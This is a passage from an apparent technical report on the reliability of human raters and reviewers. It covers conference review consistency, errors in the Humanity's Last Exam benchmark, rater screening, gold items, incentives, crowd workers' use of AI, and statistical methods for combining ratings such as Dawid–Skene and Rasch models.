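In both 2014 and 2021, a second committee would have replaced about half of the accepted papers. Agreement between committees, corrected for chance, was about 0.31 in 2014 and 0.35 in 2021, measured by kappa. Beygelzimer and colleagues found no evidence that growth had made the process noisier.

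The 2014 sample was too small to rule out a modest deterioration. The margin of error on the change is about 7 points, so the true disagreement rate could have fallen by as much as 10 points or risen by as much as 4. The 2021 figure also counts as agreements 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing their reviews. Without them, the disagreement rate is 26.6%. Some authors put more effort into answering the committee that seemed friendlier, which could have pushed the decisions further apart.

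*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), in which the 2014 organisers reanalysed their own experiment, attributes the inconsistency to subjective differences in how reviewers assess papers. That would explain why inconsistency was already high before most of the growth. Similarly, when the 2021 organisers asked senior committee members about disputed papers, 48% of the responses described a borderline paper that could have been accepted or rejected.

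Supervision hasn't kept up as the pools have continued to grow. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) reports that the reviewer list at ICLR, another leading conference, grew from 8,950 in 2024 to 18,325 in 2025. The number of area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, rose only from 624 to 823. The ratio therefore rose from 14 reviewers per area chair to 22, although some people on these lists may have done little reviewing.

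Even so, *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent decline in the quality of the median review across ICLR, NeurIPS and a rolling review system for language research. It measured how much reviews covered, how specific their suggestions were and how closely they referred to the paper. A median could miss a growing minority of very bad reviews, though, and a detailed review can still reach the wrong verdict.

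Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, found a different way for growth to reduce reliability. Between the 2023 and 2025 conferences, the variance between reviews of the same paper fell slightly, from 2.27 to 2.05. But the variance between papers fell more, from 0.73 to 0.49, because fewer papers stood out and more collected around the acceptance threshold. The reliability of a single review therefore dropped:

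$$\frac{0.73}{0.73+2.27} = 0.24 \qquad \frac{0.49}{0.49+2.05} = 0.19$$

The reviewers were no less consistent, but they had to distinguish between papers whose scores were closer together. An AI developer could see the same effect when two models improve and their answers become harder to tell apart. A fall in reliability therefore doesn't prove that the new raters are worse.

ICLR's 2027 conference, whose papers were reviewed in late 2026, had eight times as many reviewed papers as the 2023 conference. In simulations based on each year's scores, a paper that truly belonged in the top tenth had a 13% chance of rejection in 2023 and a 25% chance in 2027. Much of this increase came in the last year, when ICLR moved from six possible scores to four and the average number of reviews per paper fell from 3.9 to about 3.1. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that these two changes did far more damage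 that year than the continuing fall in reliability. Restoring 3.9 reviews per paper would take about 33,000 more reviews but would raise the share of accepted papers that belong in the top 32% only from 58.5% to 60.8%.

Results based on final scores are less alarming. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) estimated how often a second committee would have changed ICLR's decisions from 2017 to 2025 and found no robust upward trend, even though submissions grew about 24-fold. Part of the difference is that Huang used scores from after the discussion, when reviewers had moved closer together. They may have corrected mistakes or just conformed. When Arbuzov and colleagues simulated the same score changes without adding any new information, reviewers agreed more, but the accepted papers were worse.

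### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 difficult questions, shows both the benefit of a very large expert pool and the difficulty of checking its work. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the contributors, describes how they built it. Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions wrote questions in over a hundred subjects, from category theory to the pronunciation of Biblical Hebrew, a range no small team could have covered. A $500,000 prize pool and the offer of co-authorship helped attract the contributors.

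The questions went through four stages:

1. Contributors tested each question on leading AI models. Only questions that the models failed went forward, which reduced more than 70,000 attempts to about 13,000 submissions.
2. Between one and three reviewers with graduate degrees in the field scored each submission and suggested improvements.
3. Organisers and expert reviewers approved the best questions for the final set.
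4. After publication, the organisers invited the public to report errors.

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research tools, examined the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam and concluded that about 29% had answers that conflicted with published research, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to verify the answer fully. The organisers later checked a health-related subset and put the rate of expert disagreement at 18%.

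The first stage probably made the problem much worse. If a question's official answer is wrong, an AI model that answers correctly appears to fail, so the question goes forward. Suppose the experts were careful and only 5% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong official answer, which no model happened to give. All 3,500 would pass the test and make up 27% of the 13,000 submissions, and they would stay in the set unless reviewers caught them.

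In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to repair the whole benchmark. Outside specialists checked every question, and AI models attempted each one eight times to reveal suspicious answers. For questions that looked repairable, two expert teams independently proposed corrections, and a final group of experts chose between the corrections or combined them.

| Outcome | Questions | Share |
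|---|---|---|
| Sound as published | 668 | 27% |
| Repaired | 1,143 | 46% |
| Still uncertain | 689 | 28% |

A repair could also fix ambiguous wording or a missing condition, so the share of official answers that were wrong may be lower than 73%. On average, eight AI models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised benchmark, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original wording or answer was wrong. Some of the gain could come from using AI answers to help identify errors, which might favour corrections that matched the models' existing answers. Human experts made the final decisions, which limits that risk.

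The 689 uncertain questions show that a larger pool can still lack the expertise to check its answers. One specialist in an obscure field can contribute a question about it, but someone else with the same knowledge has to check the answer. Zhai and colleagues labelled each uncertain question with the expertise needed to settle it. Most would remain unresolved even with another thousand general reviewers, though one suitable specialist could settle several.

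## Selecting, training and monitoring raters

As a pool grows, its quality depends on which applicants the developer accepts and how soon it notices that a rater's work has got worse. Suppose a pharmacist applies to rate medical answers like the two about warfarin and ibuprofen. The table lists the controls in the order the pharmacist would encounter them, and again assumes each rating costs $14.

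| Control | What it catches | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and credential check | False degrees, duplicate accounts | Staff time for each applicant | A real pharmacist lends the account to someone else |
| Qualification test | People who can't apply the guidelines | $700 for 50 paid items | Applicants share answers, or take care only during the test |
| Practice with feedback | Misread instructions | More paid items and a trainer's time | Raters copy the trainer's quirks |
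| Calibration against reference raters | Unusual strictness | Reference ratings of the same items | The reference raters share a mistake |
| Gold items in live work | Carelessness, falling accuracy | A few per cent of all ratings, plus the work of settling each answer | Raters recognise the items |
| Audit of finished work | Errors on ordinary items | A senior rater's time | Auditors share the raters' blind spots |
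| Pause, retraining or removal | Problems that earlier feedback didn't fix | Lost capacity, and rating old work again | Good raters lose their place by bad luck |

Checking degrees might have kept some impostors out of Scale AI's expert programme. Projects add a qualification test because a pharmacy licence is evidence that someone knows about drugs, but not that they can apply a five-point scale the way the guidelines intend.

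These tests are less precise than their pass marks suggest. On 100 yes-or-no items with balanced labels, a kappa of 0.65 has a margin of error of about 0.15, so applicants near the pass mark pass or fail partly by luck. Giving them a second set of items is worthwhile because it reduces the risk of rejecting a good specialist.

### A protocol from 2026

*Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (Alim, Tamim and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that followed most of this sequence. Fourteen Bangladeshi undergraduates labelled about 200,000 social media comments on their country's 2024 uprising as positive, neutral or negative.

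1. After pilot training, each annotator took a qualification round and needed a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.65.
2. Two annotators labelled each comment independently. Gold items appeared at a rate of 2%.
3. When an annotator's agreement fell below the threshold, the team paused that person, retrained them on the type of comment they had misjudged and tested them again.
4. The team reviewed the affected batches and relabelled them where necessary.
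5. Two senior validators who had taken no part in adjudication relabelled 2,000 comments without seeing the final labels. They matched 94.2% of them.

All 14 annotators passed the first test, with kappas from 0.66 to 0.81. The fourth step is easy to skip but probably matters more, because a failed check casts doubt on every label the rater has produced since their last passed check, and removing the rater doesn't remove those labels from the dataset.

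The audit figure is higher than the 78.4% agreement between the first two annotators, partly because senior validators had already settled the disputed comments. The auditors came from the same group. Their agreement is good evidence that the team applied its guidelines consistently, but weaker evidence that the guidelines captured what the commenters meant.

### How many gold items it takes

A rater who gets 16 of 20 gold items right has an estimated accuracy of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval is 58% to 92%. The rater could be barely better than a coin flip or among the best in the pool.

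Suppose the developer wants to keep raters who are right 90% of the time and reject those who are right 80% of the time, making each kind of mistake only 5% of the time. The approximate number of gold items is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\,\left(\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2}+\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1}\right)}{0.9-0.8}\right)^2 \approx 133$$

where 1.645 is the normal-curve value that leaves 5% in one tail. The next table uses exact probabilities, which give a slightly higher number.

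| Gold items | Pass mark | Interval around a score of 80% | 80% raters who pass | 90% raters who fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17 | 58% to 92% | 41% | 13% |
| 50 | 43 | 67% to 89% | 19% | 12% |
| 100 | 86 | 71% to 87% | 8% | 7% |
| 135 | 116 | 72% to 86% | 5% | 5% |

At $14 per judgement, 135 gold items cost $1,890 per rater. Small checks are cheaper but unfair if a developer relies on them alone. In a pool of 500 raters who are all right 90% of the time, a 20-item check would flag about 67. Over ten such checks, each of these raters has a 76% chance of failing at least one. A failed check is therefore a better reason to send a rater more gold items than to dismiss them.

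The size of the pool affects checks with gold items even if the number of raters per item stays the same. Each of the 14 Bangladeshi annotators gave roughly 28,500 labels, so if 2% were on gold items, each person would see about 570. The raters for HelpSteer3-Preference averaged 20 to 30 judgements each. At the same 2% rate, about 60% of people who give 25 judgements would never see a gold item. Showing each of them 20 gold items would nearly double the work.

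A developer with a large pool of occasional raters can still use gold items to measure the pool as a whole. If 6,400 raters judge an average of half a gold item each, the developer gets 3,200 judgements, enough to estimate the raters' average accuracy to within about 1.5 percentage points if the gold items are varied. To measure individual raters, the developer has to test them before they start or give more work to fewer people.

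### Choosing gold items

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that a gold item needs a nearly certain answer and must look like ordinary work. They recommend using a few tens to a hundred items, because raters could learn to spot the items in a small set and exploit the system.

They tested the second requirement with 90 raters on Prolific, a platform for recruiting research participants. Some gold items were ordinary comparisons with a clear winner, and others were instructions such as "Please select the first option", a common attention check in surveys. The team compared raters who got every gold item right with those who missed at least one, measuring both groups' accuracy on the remaining work. The gap was larger when the gold items were ordinary comparisons, because only people who aren't reading at all fail an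 explicit instruction.

To find realistic gold items with little effort, Liu and colleagues took the pairs on which an existing reward model was most confident. On most of the six preference datasets they tried, human labels matched the model's choices on more than 90% of the most confident tenth of pairs. They suggest that experts then check the candidates. This check is important because if the reward model favours long answers, some of its most confident choices will be long, bad answers, and raters who correctly rejected them would be marked wrong.

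Items with answers known confidently are also easy, so a pharmacist who passes them has shown attention but may still miss a rare drug interaction. To measure expertise, a developer has to include hard items and use specialists and reference works to settle the answers.

### When a gold item punishes dissent

The claim that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin makes a good gold item because raters' answers can be checked against a drug reference. Asking raters to choose between a blunt warning and a sympathetic one would make a poor gold item. If 60% of physicians prefer the blunt version and the developer marks it as correct, 40% of honest, competent physicians will fail the item.

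Removing these raters would raise kappa, but the dataset would lose the opinion of two-fifths of the profession. The psychiatrist who gave low scores to answers with no statement that they came from an AI and the more lenient colleague would each have failed almost any gold set written by the other.

A milder version of this problem affects gold sets whose answers look nearly certain. If 80% of qualified raters support each gold answer, a careful rater will miss four out of 20 on average, which looks the same as a careless rater's record on factual items. Developers can avoid this by limiting gold items to questions that outside evidence can settle, such as whether a dose is correct, and testing raters for self-consistency on matters of taste. A rater who reverses a strong preference when shown the same pair a few weeks later has a problem unrelated to holding a minority view.

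### Whether training works

In *Developing Consistency Among Undergraduate Graders Scoring Open-Ended Statistics Tasks* (2024), Beckman, Burke and colleagues followed four undergraduates who learned to grade open-ended statistics answers. On the first day, the students had only a model solution and spoken advice. During the week, they watched a training session, wrote their own rubrics, traded them and discussed the results. They received a detailed expert rubric on the fifth day and graded the same answers again about ten weeks later. The table shows each grader's agreement with the instructor, measured by quadratically weighted kappa.

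| Grader | Day 1 | Day 5 | Week 10 | Agreement with own Day 5 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| F | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| G | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| H | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

Three graders came to agree more closely with the instructor, mostly in the first week. H did not, but H had the most experience and on Day 1 already agreed with the instructor about as closely as F and G did by Day 5. Agreement across the whole group, measured by AC2, rose from 0.688 to 0.784 and then held steady.

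The training may account for only part of the improvement, because the better rubric was introduced in the same week. A developer with a limited budget would want to know how much each contributed, but this study can't separate their effects.

The last column helps to explain the weakest result. After ten weeks, E agreed with E's own earlier scores no better than with the instructor's. More calibration would do little for someone whose standard isn't stable, but clearer criteria or fewer hours at a stretch might help. The instructor's agreement with their own earlier scores was 0.82, a realistic ceiling for this task.

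Experience without much feedback had less effect in *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026). Twenty-five people, including psychologists, teachers, parents and teenagers, looked for 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in written dialogues. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 more, then the original 30 again from scratch. The repeated sets covered 150 dialogues.

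The annotators' average time per dialogue fell from 6.6 minutes to 5.9, and their average certainty rose from 3.67 to 3.92 out of 5. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, barely changed, from 0.319 to 0.327. It rose from 0.383 to 0.405 among the experts and fell from 0.290 to 0.286 among everyone else.

Markiewicz and colleagues take the result as a sign of growing competence, and a different test gives some support for this. A language model given 30 of the later labels as examples scored 0.536 on matching the main dataset's labels, against 0.521 with the earlier ones. The gain is small, and the later examples may just resemble the test labels more, since the same annotators produced both. The rise in confidence is much clearer than the rise in quality, so developers shouldn't treat a rater's certainty as evidence that practice has worked.

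### Drift over successive batches

Raters can also get worse. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, recorded the time of every label as three students judged 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. They measured agreement with Randolph's kappa, which sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of possible labels. The overall kappa of 0.76 did not show that agreement had fallen from 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the seventh.

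Faster labelling doesn't seem to explain the fall in agreement. The typical time between labels dropped from about 20 seconds in training to under nine, but most of that speed-up came while agreement was still high. The students were also no more likely to disagree on tweets they labelled quickly.

The researchers also looked for "autopilot", in which a rater repeatedly gives the same label. Average runs of the same label grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9, mainly for two of the students. This modest increase suggests autopilot, but a batch with more negative tweets could account for some of it. With the final dataset's mix of labels in random order, an attentive rater would average runs of about 1.6.

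The strongest pattern was that the students agreed more when they labelled a tweet at about the same time. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute of one another, and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who work at the same time have similar energy and a similar sense of the borderline cases, and they recommend short, shared windows for each batch. But students who label the same tweet in the same minute may also be sitting in the same room, and near-perfect agreement could mean that they compared notes. The instructions called for independent work, but timestamps can't confirm it. The early batches also had both the shortest gaps and the freshest raters, so the effects of timing and fatigue are hard to separate.

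Agreement between raters would not reveal drift that affects them all alike. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that strain and shared working conditions could push many raters' preferences in the same direction. The paper offers tests for this hypothesis but no data yet. An easy precaution is to repeat some items from the first week throughout the project, since comparing the same raters' judgements of the same items would reveal a shift even if all the raters moved together.

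### Pay and bonuses

A piece rate, which pays raters for each judgement, rewards haste. A physician who earns $14 per comparison makes $84 an hour at ten minutes each and $168 at five. Hourly pay removes that incentive, but the developer then has to decide how long a comparison should take, and can't easily tell whether a slow rater is thinking or idle. Hourly pay doesn't prevent drift either, since the Setswana students' ratings drifted even though they were paid by the hour.

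Direct comparisons of hourly and per-task pay for preference labelling are hard to find. A reasonable compromise is to pay by the hour for difficult expert judgements, where rushing does the most damage, and by the task for short tasks where gold items can be used to check quality.

Developers can add a bonus for accuracy. Liu and colleagues analyse a contract with base pay $W_0$ and a bonus $W_b$ for raters whose results on gold items pass a test. They show that if raters respond to the incentive, their accuracy will drift towards the pass mark. Suppose raters must get 85 of 100 gold items right. A pharmacist who is 95% accurate with full effort is almost certain to earn the bonus. If the pharmacist relaxes to 90%, the chance of earning it is still 96%, so the last five points of accuracy add very little to their expected pay.

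Adding gold items makes this worse in one respect, because a more precise test lets raters aim closer to the pass mark with little risk. With strategic raters, the variance of the pass-or-fail result therefore shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$, where $n$ is the number of gold items. For a rater with fixed accuracy above the mark, it would shrink exponentially with $n$. Developers should set the mark at the accuracy they want, or pay a little more for each correct gold item so that effort above the mark still earns something. With only 20 gold items, any bonus depends heavily on luck, since a rater who is 80% accurate would win it 41% of the time at a pass mark of 17.

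### Rewarding informative answers without a key

Gold items don't help when nobody knows the right answer. Peer prediction schemes are designed for this case and reward raters based on how much their answers reveal about other raters' answers. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024) traces the idea to a 2005 paper by Miller and colleagues, alongside Prelec's related "Bayesian truth serum" of 2004.

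Paying for simple agreement would fail, because raters could all choose the first answer every time. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, build on a rule that subtracts this empty agreement:

$$\text{score} = T(x_{i,q},\, x_{j,q}) - T(x_{i,q},\, x_{j,q'})$$

Here $x_{i,q}$ is rater $i$'s label for item $q$. When there are two possible labels and honest ratings tend to agree, $T$ is 1 if two labels match and 0 if they don't. The first term compares raters $i$ and $j$ on the same item, and the second compares $i$'s label for that item with $j$'s label for a different item, $q'$. The developer averages the score over many random draws and could pay a bonus in proportion to that average.

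People who paste in answers from the same AI model can exploit the rule, because their answers agree on the same item without reflecting their own judgement. Zhang and colleagues prevent this by labelling the items with an AI model themselves and choosing $q'$ only from items with the same AI label as $q$. The next table shows an invented case with two equally common labels, an AI model that is right 80% of the time, and independent errors.

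| What both raters do | Agree on the same item | Original score | Score after matching AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge honestly, each right 85% of the time | 74.5% | 0.245 | 0.157 |
| Always choose the first answer | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Paste the same AI model's choice | 100% | 0.50 | 0 |

Under the original rule, copying pays twice as well as honest work. After matching, it pays nothing.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on MultiPref, the 10,461 comparisons that Jha later used to compare experts with crowds. They replaced some of the raters with simulated cheats who copied GPT-4, answered at random or nearly always gave the most common label. With the method, a random honest rater outscored a random cheat 85% of the time, compared with 70% for the original rule and 65% for simple agreement. Even so, some of the dataset's real raters scored below the average cheat, perhaps because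 they had harder items or were careless. A low score could justify a closer look at a rater, but docking someone's pay on that basis alone would be unfair.

The scheme also requires knowing which shortcut raters are taking. Raters who always choose the longer answer would earn 0.50 under the original rule, and matching AI labels wouldn't stop them if the AI's choices had nothing to do with length. Raters who share a common misconception would be rewarded in the same way. The reward for honest work shrinks as AI models improve. If the model in the table were right 95% of the time, honest raters would earn only 0.047, which is hard to tell from zero without many items.

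Written answers can be rewarded for how much they improve a prediction of someone else's answer. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) adapts a rule in which a source's reward is the log probability of someone else's answer given the source's answer, minus the log probability of that same answer without the source's. The paper applies the rule to evaluating and training AI models, so it provides no evidence about how paid people would respond.

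### Raters who paste in AI answers

The best estimate of how often online workers use AI in their submissions comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers, all of whom used ChatGPT at least weekly, to 712,930 submissions those workers made between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had contributed to 1.0% of the submissions, with no clear trend over time.

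Earlier estimates of AI use ranged from 0% to 35%, partly because they came from single tasks, some of which invited AI use. They also often counted workers who used AI rather than submissions made with it, which gives a much larger number. In the new data, 68% of workers had used ChatGPT for a submission at least once, but the top 5% of workers accounted for 64% of those submissions.

The 1% figure could be too high or too low. Weekly ChatGPT users probably seek AI help more than other workers do, but most also used other AI services that the study didn't observe. The submissions were for research studies, and paid preference labelling may differ. AI use was more common on better-paid and longer tasks, which is worrying for expert work at $86 an hour.

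Existing safeguards caught almost none of the AI-assisted submissions. Clients approved 99.6% of them, including all 60 that had a payment decision and came with instructions visibly banning AI. About half included choices, ratings or other fixed-format answers, which have no writing style to analyse, and Prolific's detector for AI assistance covers only open-ended questions.

Researchers who collect written answers rely heavily on impressions to spot AI-written ones. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language processing and related fields, for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026). Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowd workers, 44 had noticed AI-written responses. The most common clues were an AI-like style and unusually fast completion, each named by 64% of the 44. Only 11% had used automated detectors, and 39% had rejected submissions.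 Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to help answer the survey.

Polished, generic writing and fast answers don't prove that a rater used AI, because some people write that way and an expert may be fast when the question is easy. When cheating is rare, even a good detector will flag mostly honest submissions. Suppose 1% of 10,000 submissions are AI-assisted, and a detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It will flag 90 AI-assisted submissions and 495 honest ones, so about 85% of its flags will be wrong.

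A developer can do better by tracking each rater over time. One flag means little, but an honest rater is unlikely to collect 20 in 100 submissions if the false alarms are independent. They won't be independent for someone whose natural style triggers the detector, so a conversation or a supervised session should come before any penalty. Sehgal and colleagues also recommend combining signals across studies. Excluding the top 5% of workers would have cut the rate of AI assistance from 1.0% to 0.4%, although the researchers could identify those workers only in hindsight.

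Fully automated participants are currently an easier problem than real people who use chatbots to choose their ratings. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a March 2026 study by Çelebi, Exley and colleagues in which 98% of Prolific respondents passed a video attention check, compared with only 17% of AI agents. That check would not catch a person who watches the video and then asks a chatbot which answer is better.

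Keeping AI out doesn't guarantee good ratings. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports an experiment in which 165 crowd workers did text-labelling tasks from published papers, with copying and pasting disabled and screening for bots. The workers still agreed less with the original human coders than AI models did. A crowd worker who secretly pastes in a model's answer may therefore make the labels more accurate, but the developer loses the independent human judgement it paid for. If three supposedly separate ratings all come from the same chatbot, they contain only one opinion, which the developer could have bought directly for far less and recorded its source.

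## Combining ratings from raters of unequal reliability

Even after careful screening, some raters in a pool are better than others, and a majority vote ignores these differences. Suppose a pharmacist who is right 90% of the time says that an answer meets a criterion, and five crowd workers who are each right 60% of the time say it doesn't. The crowd workers win the vote, but the pharmacist is slightly more likely to be right.

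### Weighting votes by accuracy

This follows from Bayes' rule. Assume that raters make independent errors and that "met" and "unmet" are equally likely before anyone votes. If the criterion is met, the chance of these votes is 0.9 × 0.4⁵ = 0.0092. If it is unmet, the chance is 0.1 × 0.6⁵ = 0.0078. The probability that it is met is therefore 0.0092 / (0.0092 + 0.0078), or 54%.

Each vote multiplies the odds by $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the rater's accuracy. That is 9 for the pharmacist and 1.5 for each crowd worker. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so the calculation becomes a weighted vote in which each rater's weight is

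$$w = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The pharmacist's vote has a weight of 2.20, which is more than the five crowd workers' combined weight of 2.03. A sixth crowd worker who agreed with the other five would give them more weight than the pharmacist. If the same six people rated many items, the weighted vote would be right on 90% of them. A majority vote, with ties broken by coin flip, would be right on only 77%, so asking the pharmacist alone would be more accurate than counting all six votes equally.

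A rater who is right half the time gets a weight of zero. One who is right 40% of the time gets −0.41, so their vote counts towards the opposite answer.

Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit the weighted majority rule to Nitzan and Paroush, who showed in 1982 that it makes the fewest errors possible when raters are independent and their accuracies are known. In practice, a developer has only estimates of those accuracies. If a rater gets 16 of 20 gold items right, the confidence interval for their accuracy corresponds to weights from 0.3 to 2.4. A rater who gets all 20 right would receive an infinite weight and overrule everyone else.

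One remedy is to add an imaginary right answer and an imaginary wrong answer to every record, which lowers the perfect rater's weight to log 21, or 3.0. For very short records, Berend and Kontorovich also analyse a more cautious weight, the estimated accuracy minus one half. This weight never becomes extreme, but it gives outstanding raters too little influence. With it, the crowd workers in the example would outvote the pharmacist by 0.5 to 0.4.

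### Dawid–Skene, step by step

Gold items cost money, and a large pool may see too few of them to measure anyone. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate raters' reliability from the ratings alone. It has four steps:

1. Guess each item's label from the share of votes for each option.
2. Treat those guesses as the truth and estimate each rater's confusion matrix, a table of how often the rater gives each label to items that truly have each label.
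3. Use the matrices and Bayes' rule to re-estimate the labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

For yes-or-no labels, the full matrix has two free numbers. A lenient rater might pass 95% of the answers that meet a criterion but also 40% of those that don't. Gao and Zhou (2013), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, study a simpler version in which each rater has a single accuracy $p$:

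$$\begin{pmatrix} p & 1-p \\ 1-p & p \end{pmatrix}$$

The rows are the true labels and the columns are the rater's. The next table applies this version to three raters and five items, with both labels equally likely at the start. The last three columns give the estimated chance that the criterion is met.

| Item | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
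| 1 | Met | Met | Unmet | 67% | 83% | 94% |
| 2 | Met | Met | Unmet | 67% | 83% | 94% |
| 3 | Unmet | Unmet | Met | 33% | 17% | 6% |
| 4 | Unmet | Unmet | Unmet | 0% | 14% | 12% |
| 5 | Met | Unmet | Unmet | 33% | 39% | 54% |

Under the starting guesses, rater A's votes have a 67%, 67%, 67%, 100% and 33% chance of being right, so A's estimated accuracy is the average, 67%. The same calculation gives 73% for B and 53% for C. For item 5, A's vote multiplies the odds of "met" by 2, while B's divides them by 2.75 and C's by 1.14. The resulting odds are 0.64, a probability of 39%.

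In the second round, the estimated accuracies change to 75% for A, 79% for B and 40% for C. Because C is now below 50%, C's "unmet" on item 5 counts as weak evidence for "met", and the result for the item becomes "met" despite the two-to-one majority for "unmet". By the fifth round, the estimated probability that item 5 is met is 95%.

That is a lot of confidence to draw from five items. C looks unreliable only because A and B usually agree. If A and B were crowd workers who shared a misconception and C were a pharmacist, the votes and the result would be the same. Estimates that reach 0% or 100% can also get stuck there, so Gao and Zhou keep them slightly above 0% and below 100%.

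### When the algorithm beats a majority vote

The method is most useful when a pool has a few good raters and many poor ones. Suppose 20 people in a pool of 400 are always right and the rest guess. If everyone rates every item, a majority vote is right on about 85% of them. Gao and Zhou prove that if the number of experts grows more slowly than the square root of the pool's size, the accuracy of majority voting approaches that of a coin flip as the pool grows. Dawid–Skene can still identify the experts, given enough items.

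*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated three, five or seven votes per item from raters of varying quality, some of them adversarial. Dawid–Skene recovered the true label six to seven percentage points more often than a majority vote, and 3.0 to 3.5 points more often when there were no adversarial raters. A simpler method, weighting raters by their agreement with the consensus, did little better than a majority vote when there were three votes per item, probably because each vote made up a third of the consensus it was scored against. The simulated votes were independent, as Dawid–Skene assumes, so gains with real raters may be smaller.

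The algorithm needs raters to share items, so that their ratings can be compared, and each rater to judge enough of them. Large pools often don't meet these requirements. With $L$ possible labels, *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) counts $L(L-1)$ free parameters per rater. That makes 30 for the six-step preference scale of HelpSteer3-Preference, where the average rater gave only 20 to 30 judgements. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) notes that models with one parameter per rater cope better with sparse data.

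A single reliability score per rater can misrepresent raters who have different specialties. In Gao and Zhou's example, 25 cardiologists and 25 dermatologists all rate 10,000 heart items and 100 skin items. Each is right 80% of the time within their field and guesses outside it. Over the whole set, the dermatologists appear to be guessing, so the cardiologists' ratings determine the skin labels too, making those labels no better than coin flips. A plain majority vote gets about 99% of the skin items right. Running the algorithm separately for each field fixes the problem.

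Shared mistakes are harder to fix. Suppose ten raters all paste in answers from the same chatbot, which is right 70% of the time. Their common answer is also right 70% of the time, but a calculation that treats their votes as independent gives 99.98%. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) describes the same problem with AI models, whose agreement on a false claim can look like evidence that the claim is true.

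Even if each rater's exact accuracy is known, combining their ratings can give the wrong label when raters tend to vote together. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives a three-rater example in which the accuracies are correct but assuming independence makes the wrong label look almost certain. The paper also proves that adding more judges, each better than chance, may never remove the error. Its alternative method estimates which judges tend to vote together, and it improved the labels on three real datasets. The method would be difficult to use with thousands of people who rarely rate the same items.

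Gold items are a simpler protection. *VGGSounder* (2025), a benchmark of labelled videos, kept the labels of its gold items fixed throughout the calculation and set each rater's starting matrix from their errors on those items. It also started from a strong assumption that the project's own experts were accurate. In the five-item example, a few gold items could have shown whether C was careless or the only one who knew the answer.

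### Separating strictness from quality

Dawid–Skene sorts items into classes, so it suits a criterion that an answer either meets or doesn't. It suits scores less well. *AGORA* (2026), which combines scores from AI judges, shows that if quality varies continuously, Dawid–Skene may not beat a plain average, no matter how many items are available.

Exam designers have long used a different family of methods called item response models, in which a result depends on both the person and the question. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes GLAD, a version for raters in which the chance of a correct label is $\sigma(\alpha\beta)$, where $\alpha$ is the rater's ability and $\beta$ is how easy the item is. A rater with an ability of 2 would be right 88% of the time on an item with an ease of 1, but only 55% of the time at an ease of 0.1. Because GLAD accounts for difficulty,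 a specialist who is assigned the hard cases is less likely to look careless.

For scores, the many-facet Rasch model adds the rater's strictness. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, write it as

$$\log\frac{P_{nijk}}{P_{nij(k-1)}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \rho_j - \tau_{jk}$$

The left side is the log-odds that rater $j$ gives output $n$ a score of $k$ rather than $k-1$ on criterion $i$, such as coherence. On the right, $\theta_n$ is the quality of the output, $\delta_i$ is how hard it is to score well on that criterion, and $\rho_j$ is the rater's strictness. The last term, $\tau_{jk}$, accounts for the rater's habits, such as avoiding the ends of the scale.

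Suppose the other terms add up to 1. A lenient rater with a strictness of −0.5 would choose the higher of the two scores 82% of the time, and a strict rater with a strictness of 1 would choose it 50% of the time. The model attributes that gap to the raters' strictness and leaves the estimate of the output's quality unchanged.

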